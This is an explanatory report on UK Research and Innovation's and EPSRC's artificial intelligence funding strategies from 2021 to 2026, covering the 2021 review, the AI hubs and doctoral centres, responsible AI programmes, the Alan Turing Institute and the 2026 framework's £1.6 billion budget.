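# UKRI and EPSRC strategies for artificial intelligence, 2021 to 2026

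## The two funders and the 2021 document "Transforming our world with AI"

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the United Kingdom's main public funder of research. It began work in 2018, when the government brought together seven research councils, each covering its own disciplines, with Research England, which funds English universities, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. One of these councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), leads UKRI's work on artificial intelligence (AI). UKRI set out its aims for AI research mainly in two documents: *Transforming our world with AI* (2021), the product of a long review, and a strategic framework published in February 2026. Between the two, EPSRC ran a series of large AI funding programmes.

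UKRI's choices carry weight because it controls almost half of the UK's public-sector science and innovation funding. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, gave that figure in *Professor Dame Ottoline Leyser valedictory* (2025), the committee's hearing with UKRI's departing chief executive.

### How the money reaches researchers

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in 2023, sets UKRI's budget and owns national AI policy. While UKRI was preparing the 2021 review, its budget came from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. UKRI divides its budget among its parts, and for years it announced an overall settlement for each council. In December 2025 it split the budget into four "buckets" instead, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research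 areas* (2025). Funding for curiosity-driven work stayed broadly flat under the new system, while priority subjects gained. EPSRC kept its lead on AI. In the 2026 framework, UKRI names Charlotte Deane, EPSRC's executive chair, as responsible for UKRI's whole AI programme.

Researchers can get this money in two main ways. In applicant-led funding, also known as "responsive" or standard funding, they propose the project themselves. In a directed call, the funder picks the subject and researchers compete to work on it. Researchers can apply to EPSRC for applicant-led funding at any time, and a proposal may cross disciplines as long as most of the work lies in engineering and the physical sciences, according to the AI and robotics entry in UKRI's *Area of investment and support* series. EPSRC defines AI broadly, as any computing technology that aims to reproduce or surpass abilities that would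 need intelligence in a human, such as learning, planning or creativity, according to the series' separate entry on AI technologies.

A priority in a strategy document gets money only once UKRI or one of its councils gives it a budget, usually inside a larger programme. Staff then write a call for proposals that sets the subject, the funding available and who may apply. Universities submit proposals, outside experts review them, and a panel ranks them. The council funds them in that order until the budget runs out. A grant normally pays 80% of full economic cost, which is the whole cost of a project to the university, including buildings and administration. At that rate, a university receives £800,000 for a £1 million project and must find the rest elsewhere.

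UKRI's recent call *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* seeks work on explainable AI, methods that let people understand why a system produced a given output. UKRI describes the call as a pilot for a possible series, "subject to budgets", on priorities that respond to its 2026 framework, among other things.

Researchers sometimes propose the idea for a programme. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which aimed to make autonomous machines safe, reliable and trusted, began as a submission from the research community to an EPSRC scheme for "Big Ideas". According to UKRI, it then received £33.7 million from the Strategic Priorities Fund. Its central hub and six research groups started work in 2020, the year before UKRI published its views on AI.

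### The review and the problem it named

EPSRC led the review in 2019 and 2020, with colleagues from every part of UKRI. The review aimed to map AI research and innovation in the UK, find what was holding them back and decide what kind of support would help. By UKRI's count, stakeholders from more than 300 organisations took part. An external advisory group worked alongside UKRI's steering and project groups.

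UKRI dates the report to February 2021, but techUK, a trade association for technology companies, described it as "recently published" on 27 January in *UKRI publish new report 'Transforming our world with AI'* (2021). The PDF's filename on UKRI's website contains 120221, which looks like the date 12 February 2021. Most likely UKRI released the text in January and posted the present file a couple of weeks later.

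UKRI built its case on a gap between research and use. According to its *AI review*, a summary on its website, the UK ranked third in the world for AI research and innovation but only eleventh for its ability to "realise innovation and impact" from AI. The summary gives no source for either ranking. The third place almost certainly comes from the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by the news company Tortoise Media, because the 2021 review lists the index among its references. Amanda Solloway, then science minister, cited the index for the same ranking in October 2020, in evidence to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020).

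The eleventh place is harder to trace, but it most likely comes from Tortoise's development score. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), describing the index's 2023 edition, explains that Tortoise scores "research" and "development" separately. If the ranking does come from the development score, it supports UKRI's argument less than it appears to, because a low score would not show that British firms and hospitals were slow to use AI. Tortoise counts development as part of innovation, which covers technical breakthroughs and new methods, and scores commercial ventures under another heading.

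The index has limits, some of which its director, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, acknowledged in an interview with Zicari (2020), *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*. The first edition combined about 150 indicators for 54 countries. She called the weights "subjectively constructed" but said tests had shown that they mattered little compared with the underlying data. She credited Britain's position to its talent and universities and said slow patent applications had held it back. Tortoise also left ethics out, partly because it saw no agreement on the most ethical way to develop AI. The ranking could therefore support UKRI's economic argument but not its case for responsible AI.

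Alongside the ranking, UKRI gave an estimate that AI could raise growth and productivity in leading countries by 20% to 25% within ten years. The *AI Roadmap*, a set of recommendations from the UK AI Council, the government's independent expert committee on AI, attributes the same figure to 2018 modelling by the consultancy McKinsey. The estimate is for leading countries in general and is not a forecast for the UK.

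In the 2021 review, UKRI argued that existing AI was not good enough for many real-world uses, and that improving it would take more research as well as more innovation, even though the UK already did well at research and badly at using it. This reasoning links the eleventh place to a programme of university science, and explains why the words "next generation" come up so often.

### Eleven areas in two groups

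UKRI set out its proposals in a diagram of eleven areas. Four are kinds of research to promote and seven are conditions that research needs. The table pairs each area with the matching aim in the executive summary.

| Group | Area | What UKRI wanted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Research to promote | Next-generation AI technologies | Support creative, discovery-led research |
| | New capabilities for responsible AI | Develop AI that is responsible and trustworthy, drawing on public opinion |
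| | AI for use in the real world | Design systems with an understanding of where people will use them |
| | Application-driven research and innovation | Bring researchers and innovators together with "problem owners", the organisations that have a problem to solve |
| Conditions to create | Skilled people | Recruit, train and keep people with a broad range of skills |
| | Business | Help firms develop and deploy AI to become more productive and competitive |
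| | A connected research community | Have a central organisation convene it |
| | Interdisciplinary work | Promote work across disciplines and sectors |
| | International work | Collaborate abroad on excellent research and shared opportunities |
| | Data and compute | Stop access to data and computing power from being a barrier |
| | Public engagement | Make it part of the research that UKRI funds |

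UKRI used "next-generation AI" to mean technologies with capabilities that existing systems lacked and that were needed for practical uses. It did not tie the term to a particular method, such as the neural networks behind most recent progress. The research was to be "discovery-led", so researchers would largely choose their own methods, and applicant-led grants suit such work.

For responsible AI, UKRI asked for technical work on "new capabilities", which makes trustworthiness something for engineers to build as well as for regulators to require. It also saw a social side to responsible AI, and wanted designers to understand the setting in which people would use a system and to consider public opinion. One of the review's case studies concerns fairer decisions by algorithms, a typical subject for responsible AI research.

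None of the eleven areas is devoted to AI safety in the narrower sense of research on keeping very capable systems under human control and preventing severe accidents or misuse. Some of this research would fit under responsible AI, since a system that its operators cannot control would be hard to trust. But the executive summary's wording suggests a focus on fairness, context and public confidence, and its list of aims doesn't include the word "safe", which UKRI used for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme.

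For applications UKRI named eight areas:

- business productivity
- science and research
- health
- environment and energy
- sustainable agriculture and food
- defence and security
- the creative industries
- government policy and public services

The list seems to cover every large part of the economy. The review's case studies are just as varied. One is about LabGenius, a company that uses AI to discover protein-based medicines, and another is about a British band that used AI developed in the UK to rework a chart-topping album.

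Some of the seven conditions referred to existing organisations. For data and computing, UKRI cited organisations including Health Data Research UK and Administrative Data Research UK, which help researchers use health and government records, and the Hartree Centre, which provides supercomputing to industry. For the research community, UKRI wanted a central organisation "building on the successes of The Alan Turing Institute", the national institute for data science and AI, but did not say that the institute itself should have this role. The UK AI Council explicitly wanted the government to "cement" the Turing as a truly national institute with assured long-term funding, though it also complained that the institute's original membership model excluded excellent research teams elsewhere in the country.

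### The money UKRI counted

The 2021 review put UKRI's existing AI portfolio at more than £1 billion, in three parts: £530 million for people and skills, £410 million for "key strategic investments using or supporting the development of AI", and £135 million for research and innovation. These total £1,075 million, with about half for people and skills and about an eighth for research and innovation.

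The people and skills category includes two well-known schemes. UKRI's Centres for Doctoral Training in AI train yearly groups of PhD students. UKRI put £100 million into 16 of them in 2018, and Solloway told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the government was delivering 1,000 new PhDs over five years. The Turing AI Fellowships are a £46 million scheme to attract and keep leading researchers. Together, the two schemes account for at most £146 million, little more than a quarter of the category. The rest is probably studentships and fellowships that the councils awarded through their general schemes and UKRI classed as AI.

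The strategic investments are a more loosely defined category. *Building on strong foundations*, a UKRI web page about its existing AI work, includes AI for Science and Government among its examples. That programme, which The Alan Turing Institute delivered, seems to belong in this category, as does the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. But the phrase "using or supporting" would also cover a medical or environmental project in which AI was only a tool, so the £410 million does not measure spending on AI research alone.

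The £135 million for research and innovation presumably covers individual projects in universities and companies. If it includes most applicant-led grants, in which researchers choose their own questions, then those grants came from the smallest of the three parts of the funding, although discovery-led research comes first in the list of aims.

The total is also a poor guide to yearly spending, because it includes awards that run for several years. Changes over time are hard to track too. In April 2024 DSIT (2024) told a House of Lords committee that UKRI's AI portfolio was worth "more than £1 billion", the same phrase used three years earlier, although the total now included new research hubs. It is also hard to compare the total with other countries' figures. The UK AI Council noted that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its AI strategy up to 2025 and that France had pledged €1.5 billion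 up to 2022. Those were commitments under national plans, whereas UKRI's total counted grants already made.

### Whether it was a strategy

UKRI and the government have used several names for UKRI's 2021 review, *Transforming our world with AI*. Before it was published, Solloway told the House of Lords Liaison Committee about "the upcoming UKRI AI strategy", adding that "there are lots of strategies", while the AI Council expected a "UKRI AI review". The document's download page has the label "Strategy" at the top and the word "report" just below. UKRI calls it "our statement" in *How we work in artificial intelligence*.

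The review is closer to a statement than a strategy. UKRI did not rank the eleven areas or the eight fields of application, so an official with money for only three of them could not use the review to choose between them. The list of aims uses the verbs "aim to support" and "seek to ensure", and includes no sums, deadlines or measures of success. The review describes a future 20 years ahead in which AI is pervasive and has fulfilled its potential as a general-purpose technology, one that changes most of the economy as electricity did. UKRI also wanted to enable "adventure and creativity" in research, which is a reasonable aim for a science funder but very difficult to check.

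This restraint had some justification. UKRI depends on ministers for its budget, and the government's spending review of November 2020 had mostly settled budgets for a single year, so a promise of new money for AI over five or ten years would have had little backing. A broad document could still help UKRI argue for funds. The UK AI Council treated UKRI's document as a source of suggestions on which the government could build, and looked to a future national strategy to set priorities and a timetable. The government published one, DCMS's *National AI Strategy* (2021), in September 2021.

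UKRI's later account supports the modest reading. *Moving forward*, a UKRI web page from after publication, described the document as setting out "our aspirations". It said UKRI was still talking to universities, businesses and the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and would use what it learned to "establish our next steps". In February 2026 UKRI presented its new framework as its first AI strategy and called the 2021 text simply a "document", which is a fairer description than the label on the download page.

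## How EPSRC turned the 2021 priorities into research programmes

In September 2022, EPSRC (2022) published a three-year delivery plan that included a budget for the aims of the 2021 review. EPSRC set seven research priorities, three for discovery research in its core disciplines and four for national needs (net zero, health, quantum technologies, and "AI, digitalisation and data"). An eighth priority, for skills, infrastructure and partnerships, supported the rest.

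For AI, EPSRC planned to spend £80 million on up to eight hubs, which are large research centres run by several universities. It also planned to double the number of its most senior Turing AI Fellows, replace its doctoral centres with a new set costing £117 million, and give The Alan Turing Institute at least £10 million a year more to bring the field together. Smaller sums would go to cybersecurity and to digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a real system. EPSRC called national security a key outcome of the whole priority, whereas defence and security had been one of eight fields of application in the 2021 review.

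The hubs were large for AI research but a small part of EPSRC's spending. Their £80 million over five years averages £16 million a year, or about 2.4% of the £661 million core budget EPSRC expected for 2024 to 2025. EPSRC also reserved at least £200 million for applicant-led discovery research across all its subjects, and AI researchers could compete for that money.

### The strategy diagram

EPSRC (2022) explained its plans to researchers at an AI "town hall" meeting on 2 December 2022. In the slides, a strategy diagram condensed the eleven areas of the 2021 review into six:

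- new AI capabilities, such as systems that are sustainable, interact with people in new ways or can learn from small and sparse data
- AI for specific challenges
- innovation and adoption by businesses
- responsible and trustworthy AI, including research to inform regulation and standards
- connectivity between researchers, companies and other users of AI
- a supporting environment of skilled people, data and infrastructure

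EPSRC said it chose health as a challenge because the UK was already strong there, net zero because the need was pressing, and defence, security and government because the country needed its own capabilities. It added AI for science as an opportunity that "only UKRI will deliver". It did not include agriculture or the creative industries, which the 2021 review had listed alongside these fields.

EPSRC opened the calls for its hubs, its largest AI research programme of the period, on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT that came to dominate the field, do not appear in the slides.

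EPSRC's main web page on AI, UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*, still presents the 2021 review as the source of EPSRC's vision. The page, which EPSRC updated on 12 November 2026, does not mention the framework that UKRI had published nine months earlier.

### From priority to award: the nine hubs

EPSRC divided the £80 million between two calls. The first, UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, offered £20 million for up to three hubs, with £6 million to £8 million for each. EPSRC required the hubs to work on foundational or theoretical problems, such as how and why modern AI systems work, but deliberately set no other research priorities. It said that the range of possible research was broad and that it wanted approaches that would serve future needs as well as current ones.

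EPSRC's examples included algorithmic bias, reasoning about cause and effect, and weaknesses in a system's interpretability, verifiability or robustness. At the town hall, it called them "examples (but not steers!)". It firmly excluded only proposals that merely applied existing AI methods to a new subject. This approach was close to the "discovery-led" research that UKRI had put first in its list of aims in 2021.

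In the second call, UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research*, EPSRC offered £60 million for up to six hubs and gave more direction. Applicants for a real-data hub had to choose from four areas:

- uncertainty quantification, which measures how far people can rely on a system's output
- real-time and dynamic data
- complex data, such as data that are noisy, sparse or held in several places
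- hybrid AI, a term that usually means combining machine learning with explicit rules or scientific models

They also had to apply their methods to a real problem, with a partner, before their funding ended. Applicants for a science hub had to develop new AI together with a scientific or engineering discipline. EPSRC's examples were chemistry, engineering, materials science and physics. Three-quarters of the hub money went to the call that required researchers to work with people who had a problem to solve. This fits UKRI's complaint in 2021 that the UK was much better at AI research than at using it.

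In both calls, EPSRC selected hubs in three stages: outline, full proposal and interview. Teams submitted short outlines by 9 February 2023, and a panel from universities and industry judged how well each one fitted the call, how strong the team was and how new the research would be. EPSRC then published summaries of the successful outlines, including a set titled *AI hubs for real data*, so that other researchers could offer to join before the full proposal stage. Members of unsuccessful teams could also offer to join, but a hub could not change its vision or its core leaders.

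Full proposals were due on 8 June 2023. Outside experts reviewed them in writing, and EPSRC rejected any proposal that most reviewers opposed. The rest went to interview. When judging "national importance", assessors could consider how a hub fitted the 2021 review, which UKRI by then called its "statement of opportunities on AI". National importance was a secondary criterion in the foundations call.

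EPSRC made its final selection from both calls together because it wanted hubs that complemented one another. It could therefore turn down a highly ranked proposal if another hub already covered the same topics. This was reasonable for a programme meant to connect the field, but it gave EPSRC's staff and panels more influence over the hubs' subjects than the open wording of the foundations call suggests.

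In February 2024 EPSRC announced nine hubs, which UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* describes one by one.

| Call | Hub | Lead university | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Erlangen AI Hub | Oxford | Geometry, topology and probability as a basis for better AI methods |
| | ProbAI | Lancaster | Building probability and measures of uncertainty into AI |
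| | INFORMED-AI | Bristol | Information theory for AI systems spread over many devices |
| Real data and science | AIchemy | Liverpool and Imperial College London | AI and robotics for discoveries in chemistry |
| | APRIL | Edinburgh | Faster design of electronic materials, devices and microchips |
| | AI4CI | Bristol | Collective intelligence from real-time data, for example on cities and pandemics |
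| | CHAI | Edinburgh | Cause and effect in healthcare data |
| | AI Hub in Generative Models | University College London | Reliable and responsible generative AI |
| | National Edge AI Hub | Newcastle | Protecting AI that runs close to the source of its data from cyber attacks |

EPSRC had planned up to eight hubs but funded nine, the most that the two calls allowed. The chemistry and electronics hubs clearly belong to the science strand, and the other four hubs in the second call were probably funded through the real-data strand. If so, that strand was fairly flexible, since it funded a hub on generative models, which were not one of its four areas.

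The nine hubs share many members. According to the partner lists in Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*, Imperial College London leads or belongs to seven of them. This overlap should help the hubs exchange ideas, which EPSRC wanted.

### Doctoral centres, fellowships and challenge projects

The new doctoral centres followed the 2021 review more closely than the hubs did. Applicants for a UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training had to choose at least one of seven priority areas, which EPSRC listed at the town hall. Six of them came from the review's eight fields of application: science, health, environment and energy, agriculture and food, defence and security, and the creative industries. Agriculture and the creative industries had been missing from the challenges in the strategy diagram. The seventh area was responsible and trustworthy AI, which was now a separate subject. The review's other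 two fields, business productivity and government, became optional themes.

UKRI funded 12 centres with the £117 million and expects them to train around 900 students over eight years, at about £130,000 a student. The first students started in the 2024 to 2025 academic year. EPSRC also ran a competition worth up to £324 million for doctoral centres in all its subjects, and some of those centres work on AI.

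The Turing AI Fellowships supported researchers later in their careers. The original £46 million paid for 30 fellows, including five "world-leading researchers" whom the government named in July 2021. A further £20 million doubled that group of five, as intended, with two more fellows starting in October 2023 and three in October 2024, at an average of £4 million each. UKRI (2026) has since announced 20 more Turing AI Fellows under its new framework.

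The Treasury directly awarded the money for the doctoral centres and the extra fellowships, as EPSRC told the town hall. UKRI and EPSRC could decide which subjects and people to support with it, but they had not weighed the £117 million for PhD students against, say, a second round of hubs. The 2021 portfolio had also been weighted heavily towards people and skills, probably partly because of decisions by ministers.

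For health and net zero, EPSRC mostly funded ordinary research projects. It spent £13 million on each area. UKRI lists 22 health projects and seven net zero projects, so the average award was about £600,000 for health and nearly £1.9 million for net zero. The net zero projects include work on carbon capture, biogas production, planting new woodland and breeding miscanthus, a grass grown for fuel. They had to have clear routes to practical use, which again reflects the concern with application throughout the 2021 review.

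### Responsible AI and what it covers

UKRI has funded responsible AI through three main programmes. The oldest, the £33.7 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, combined engineering with law, ethics and social science. The second, Responsible AI UK, is a £30.7 million consortium led by the University of Southampton. In an assessment of the funding call from November 2022, UKRI traced the call directly to the 2021 review and the consultation behind it.

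The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), another part of UKRI, runs the third, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). It began as an £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. In February 2024 AHRC announced ten six-month studies worth £2 million in total, on subjects such as AI in schools, police ethics committees and the working conditions of creative workers. It also confirmed £7.6 million for a second phase lasting until 2027 to 2028, according to UKRI.

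The three responsible AI programmes total about £80 million, as much as the nine hubs. The hubs, doctoral centres, fellowships, and health and net zero projects total about £289 million, so responsible AI accounts for a little over a fifth of the combined total. Its share is about a sixth if Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and the original fellowships, which both began before the review, are left out. These shares somewhat understate the funding for responsible AI, because it was also one of the seven doctoral areas and every hub had to consider the social effects of its work. EPSRC also put £9 million into partnerships with American researchers, partly on "safer, responsible, and trustworthy AI".

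Responsible AI UK mostly studies how institutions use AI. RAi UK (2025), the consortium's annual report, covers 28 projects in fields including policing, health, education, transport and the creative industries. One of the larger projects, PROBabLE Futures, follows uncertain AI outputs through the criminal justice system. A facial recognition match, for example, is only a probability, but police or a court may later treat it as a fact. Its researchers are writing a checklist for police forces and collecting studies of mock trials to learn how uncertain AI evidence affects a verdict.

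Another project, MusicRAI, works on music generators that need only small collections of recordings, because mainstream systems favour Western traditions. AdSoLve is more relevant to the most advanced systems, since it studies the limitations of large language models in medical and social uses.

Very little of this concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend, even when it is too capable for them to check all its work. None of the 28 project titles refers to alignment or to the control of advanced models. The consortium's chief executive, Sarvapali Ramchurn, was a senior adviser to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, but he advised mainly on AI's sustainability.

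The hubs may contribute indirectly to alignment research. Better measures of uncertainty could help people judge when to trust a model. Interpretability, a major branch of alignment research, was one of EPSRC's examples in the foundations call, but EPSRC did not require any hub to work on it, and the three winning teams built their proposals around mathematical approaches. There was a reasonable case for this division of labour once the government had the AI Security Institute, a separate body for the risks of advanced models. But EPSRC had settled the design of its programmes about a year before the institute existed, so the institute can't have been the original reason for the division.

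### What the programmes have reported

Most evidence of results comes from the programmes themselves. RAi UK counted 157 publications, 103 collaborations and partnerships, 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy by August 2025. The figures come from Researchfish, an online system in which researchers report what their grants have produced. They show that the programme was active, but they have no comparison group and are little evidence of whether any police force or hospital now uses AI more responsibly. An "influence on policy" could range from a changed law to a citation in a consultation.

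The consortium's figures for further funding are also inconsistent. It recorded £1.9 million in Researchfish but estimated elsewhere in the same report that it had secured at least £3 million. Even the higher figure is only about a tenth of the original grant. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme's own team wrote the brochure on its impact.

In both calls, EPSRC required each hub to set objectives and performance indicators within six months of starting. In the foundations call, UKRI also required progress reports twice a year and reserved the right to suspend a grant if performance was unacceptable. This is a clear improvement on the 2021 review, which had no measures of success. But each hub chooses its own indicators, so it will be hard to compare the nine hubs or assess what the £80 million achieved overall.

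The one concrete result on connectivity is the first UK AI Research Symposium, which Responsible AI UK and two of the hubs, AI4CI and the National Edge AI Hub, held at Northumbria University in September 2025. It drew 340 researchers from 59 institutions, and Responsible AI UK described it as the first event to bring the UKRI-funded AI research community together. More than four years earlier, UKRI had called for a central organisation to do this. The Alan Turing Institute, its model for the role, was not among the symposium's organisers.

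### The Alan Turing Institute as convener

UKRI had stopped short of naming the Turing as convener in 2021, but by 2022 EPSRC was giving the institute extra money for its "national convening and leadership role". But EPSRC gave it little power over the hubs. Applicants were told that EPSRC expected hubs to develop links with the institute but would not require them to, and that earlier work with the Turing would not count in a proposal's favour. Each hub would also govern itself. This kept the competition fair to universities with no ties to the institute, but the Turing had to persuade the hubs to work with it.

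An independent panel reviewed the Alan Turing Institute for EPSRC in a report published in April 2024. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* presented the findings as recommendations for building on the institute's success. In its response, EPSRC (2024) welcomed the panel's view that a national institute had clear value. But the panel also concluded that the Turing needed reform to keep its level of funding and build on its national role, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*.

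The same year, the institute received a five-year package of £100 million. That is £20 million a year, more than EPSRC's average annual spending on all nine hubs.

UKRI reviewed the Turing again and published the result in early April 2026, after claims about the institute's internal culture and the start of a programme to transform it. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but found strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's headline, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), was a little harsher than the finding.

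The review panel recommended that the institute adopt a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also wanted the institute to bring back outside scientific advice, set its priorities more openly and agree with EPSRC on a way to measure value for money. The mission would be a large change from the role EPSRC had planned for the institute in 2022. An institute built around defence could still bring defence researchers together, but it would be poorly suited to being the centre for hubs that work on chemistry, healthcare and electronics.

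By the end of November 2026, a midterm review had found "positive progress" on the Alan Turing Institute's value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Some critics had earlier called for the government to close the institute.

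## The 2026 UKRI AI framework and its £1.6 billion

UKRI published its *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework* on 19 February 2026, during an international AI summit in India. The framework set outcomes for 2031 in each of six priority areas, and UKRI had £1.6 billion to spend on AI between 2026 and 2030. The 2021 review had set out broad aims without deadlines or funding figures.

### The six priority areas

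UKRI listed three or four outcomes for each area, followed by the actions it would take. The table gives the main ones.

| Area | Outcome by 2031 | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Technology development and future foundations | The UK leads the world in five technical fields and has stronger AI companies of its own | Invest "at scale" in the underlying mathematics, computer science and engineering |
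| AI transforming research | Science is faster and easier to reproduce, and researchers across the UK have fair access to AI tools | Carry out the government's AI for Science Strategy with DSIT |
| AI skills and talent | The UK has more technical experts and more people able to lead AI companies and research groups | Expand doctoral and fellowship schemes designed with industry |
| Innovation and adoption | AI brings measurable productivity gains, and takes less time and money to deploy in the NHS and in climate, food and energy systems | Find and support AI companies that could grow, and fund places to test new systems |
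| Responsible and trustworthy AI | Regulated sectors use systems with demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability | Bring researchers, regulators and users together in single funding programmes |
| Data and infrastructure | Researchers have fair access to greener computing and to reusable data that protect privacy | Build up the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a public pool of AI computing power |

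The innovation and adoption area has eight actions, twice as many as any other. They include working with regulators to make new products less risky to adopt, and with national security agencies on cyber defence.

UKRI gave no starting figures or numerical targets for several outcomes that could be measured. For example, it could record how long a hospital takes to bring an AI tool into use, and what it costs, both now and in 2031. It could also count newly trained specialists, or the AI products in regulated sectors that have passed an independent assessment. UKRI did not say how it would measure the "measurable" productivity gains, and it would be hard to separate the effect of its grants from everything else that is spreading AI through the economy. Other outcomes are too vague to test, such as the aim that regulation and public trust will have adapted to "an AI-enabled world".

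UKRI's delivery plan for the whole organisation gives a firmer number. UKRI will work towards at least £3 of additional investment for every £1 of public money it puts into government priorities and growing companies, over at least five years. At that ratio, the £1.6 billion AI budget would have to attract about £4.8 billion.

### The five technical fields

UKRI did not define the five fields in the framework, but the terms have fairly settled meanings:

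- Explainable AI would show a doctor, for example, which part of a scan led a system to suspect a tumour.
- Human-in-the-loop systems leave a person to check, correct or approve what the AI does, usually before it takes effect.
- Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as web browsers.
- Edge computing runs AI on or near the device that collects the data, such as a camera or a factory machine, instead of in a distant data centre.
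- Sustainable AI uses less energy and fewer materials. In a separate call on the subject, UKRI asked for speculative research that could bring a "step change".

UKRI gave little reason for choosing these five. It offered them as examples of areas of "UK strength and potential". According to UKRI, Deane said at the launch that it had to make bold choices where the UK could lead the world. The framework does not compare the UK with other countries, or the five areas with fields that UKRI left out.

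There is still a plausible case for most of the list. Edge and sustainable AI could suit a country that cannot match the computing power of the largest American companies. Explainable systems with human checks suit hospitals, banks and other regulated users. When UKRI announced its new AI labs, Jakob Foerster, an Oxford researcher who leads one of them, made the similar argument that the UK cannot win by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing.

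Agentic AI fits this reasoning least well, because companies with very large computing budgets also build the leading agents. It is also in tension with human-in-the-loop AI, since an agent saves time mainly when nobody has to approve each step. Research on when an agent should stop and ask a person would help both fields, but UKRI did not make this connection.

### Alignment, misuse and responsible AI

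The framework mentions alignment and malicious use only once each, in Deane's foreword. She wrote that safe deployment would require UKRI to take account of "issues such as alignment, environmental impact, malicious use, and appropriate regulation". The framework has no outcome or action specifically for either alignment or malicious use.

Safety has a slightly larger place, as one of four kinds of technical research that UKRI named for support in the responsible and trustworthy area. The others are assurance, explainability and reducing bias. Assurance means gathering evidence, for example through tests and audits, that a system meets its requirements. UKRI would also fund research on the social side of deployment, studies to inform policy and regulation, and international work on standards.

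UKRI also plans to give the AI projects it funds tools and training in responsible development, and to make these compulsory "where appropriate". This could have more effect than a separate research programme because it could reach AI projects in every discipline, but UKRI did not say which projects would have to take part.

Researchers studying how to keep very capable systems under human control could probably apply for money under "safety" or "explainability". But the area's outcomes concern international standards and products in regulated sectors, such as a medical device or a bank's lending model. They do not cover models that deceive their testers or help someone make a weapon. UKRI also wants to attract frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, but did not discuss the particular risks of their work.

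UKRI's published budget does not divide the AI money among the six areas, so it does not show how much UKRI will spend on responsible AI. The most concrete activity UKRI has named for 2026 to 2027 is training for small and medium-sized companies through the BRAID programme. The government has put new safety money elsewhere, with an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

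### What the £1.6 billion covers

The £1.6 billion figure comes from tables in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published in December 2025, two months before UKRI launched the framework. The exact figure is £1,584 million, of which £1,133 million is for AI research that serves government priorities and £452 million is for supporting AI companies (the parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding).

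| Financial year | AI budget, both lines |
|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | about £244 million |
| 2027 to 2028 | about £363 million |
| 2028 to 2029 | about £455 million |
| 2029 to 2030 | about £524 million |

The yearly budget therefore more than doubles, and a third of the money comes in the final year. Even so, AI gets only about 4% of UKRI's four-year budget of £38.6 billion.

UKRI called AI its "biggest single investment area" for the period. This is true only compared with other individual sectors and technologies. Life sciences will get £1.5 billion, slightly less than AI, according to techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy*, while curiosity-driven research across all subjects will get £14.5 billion.

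AI stands out more for its growth. The annual budget for government priorities, which includes most of the AI money, rises by £252 million between 2026–27 and 2029–30, according to figures in Times Higher Education. AI's share rises by £254 million, from £143 million to £397 million, so the rest of that budget shrinks by about £2 million even before inflation.

EPSRC's applicant-led budget stays between £292 million and £295 million a year, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. It covers all of engineering and the physical sciences. In 2026 to 2027 it is larger than UKRI's AI budget, but by 2029 to 2030 the AI budget will be almost 1.8 times as large.

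The £1.6 billion leaves out a good deal of spending that helps AI. The largest item left out is £750 million for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh, which has its own line in UKRI's tables and will serve other sciences too. UKRI also funds AI work within its other programmes and through applicant-led grants. In the tables, the £1.6 billion consists only of the lines for government priorities and companies, although techUK described it as including curiosity-driven research.

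However, the headline figure includes work that UKRI does on behalf of DSIT, and these sums could change as plans develop, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. DSIT no longer exists. In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide the department's functions between other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which now oversees UKRI's budget. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, so the department that oversees UKRI's budget is no longer in charge of national AI policy.

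The launch notice also listed three sums that the government or UKRI had announced before, which UKRI openly acknowledged:

- up to £250 million for AIRR cloud computing, announced in July 2025
- up to £137 million for AI in science, starting with drug discovery, announced in November 2025
- £36 million to upgrade Dawn, a supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, announced in January 2026

These add up to as much as £423 million. UKRI did not explain how much of this falls within the £1.6 billion. The government's press release that day left out the £250 million. According to the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, the £137 million is also part of £2 billion that the government is spending to deliver its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Adding the government's total to UKRI's could therefore count some money twice.

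### From council budgets to UKRI-wide programmes

UKRI no longer announces an overall settlement for each council. It publishes each council's budget for applicant-led research but not the council's other income. It is setting up "priority programmes" for sectors such as AI and life sciences. One senior person (Deane, for AI) leads each programme, with a team from several councils. Each programme replaces what UKRI described as "multiple programmes across UKRI councils".

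The change should make it easier to fund work that crosses disciplines or moves from a university into a company, because collaborators would no longer need to fit their plans to separate schemes. The change also gives UKRI's central leadership more influence over how much funding each subject receives.

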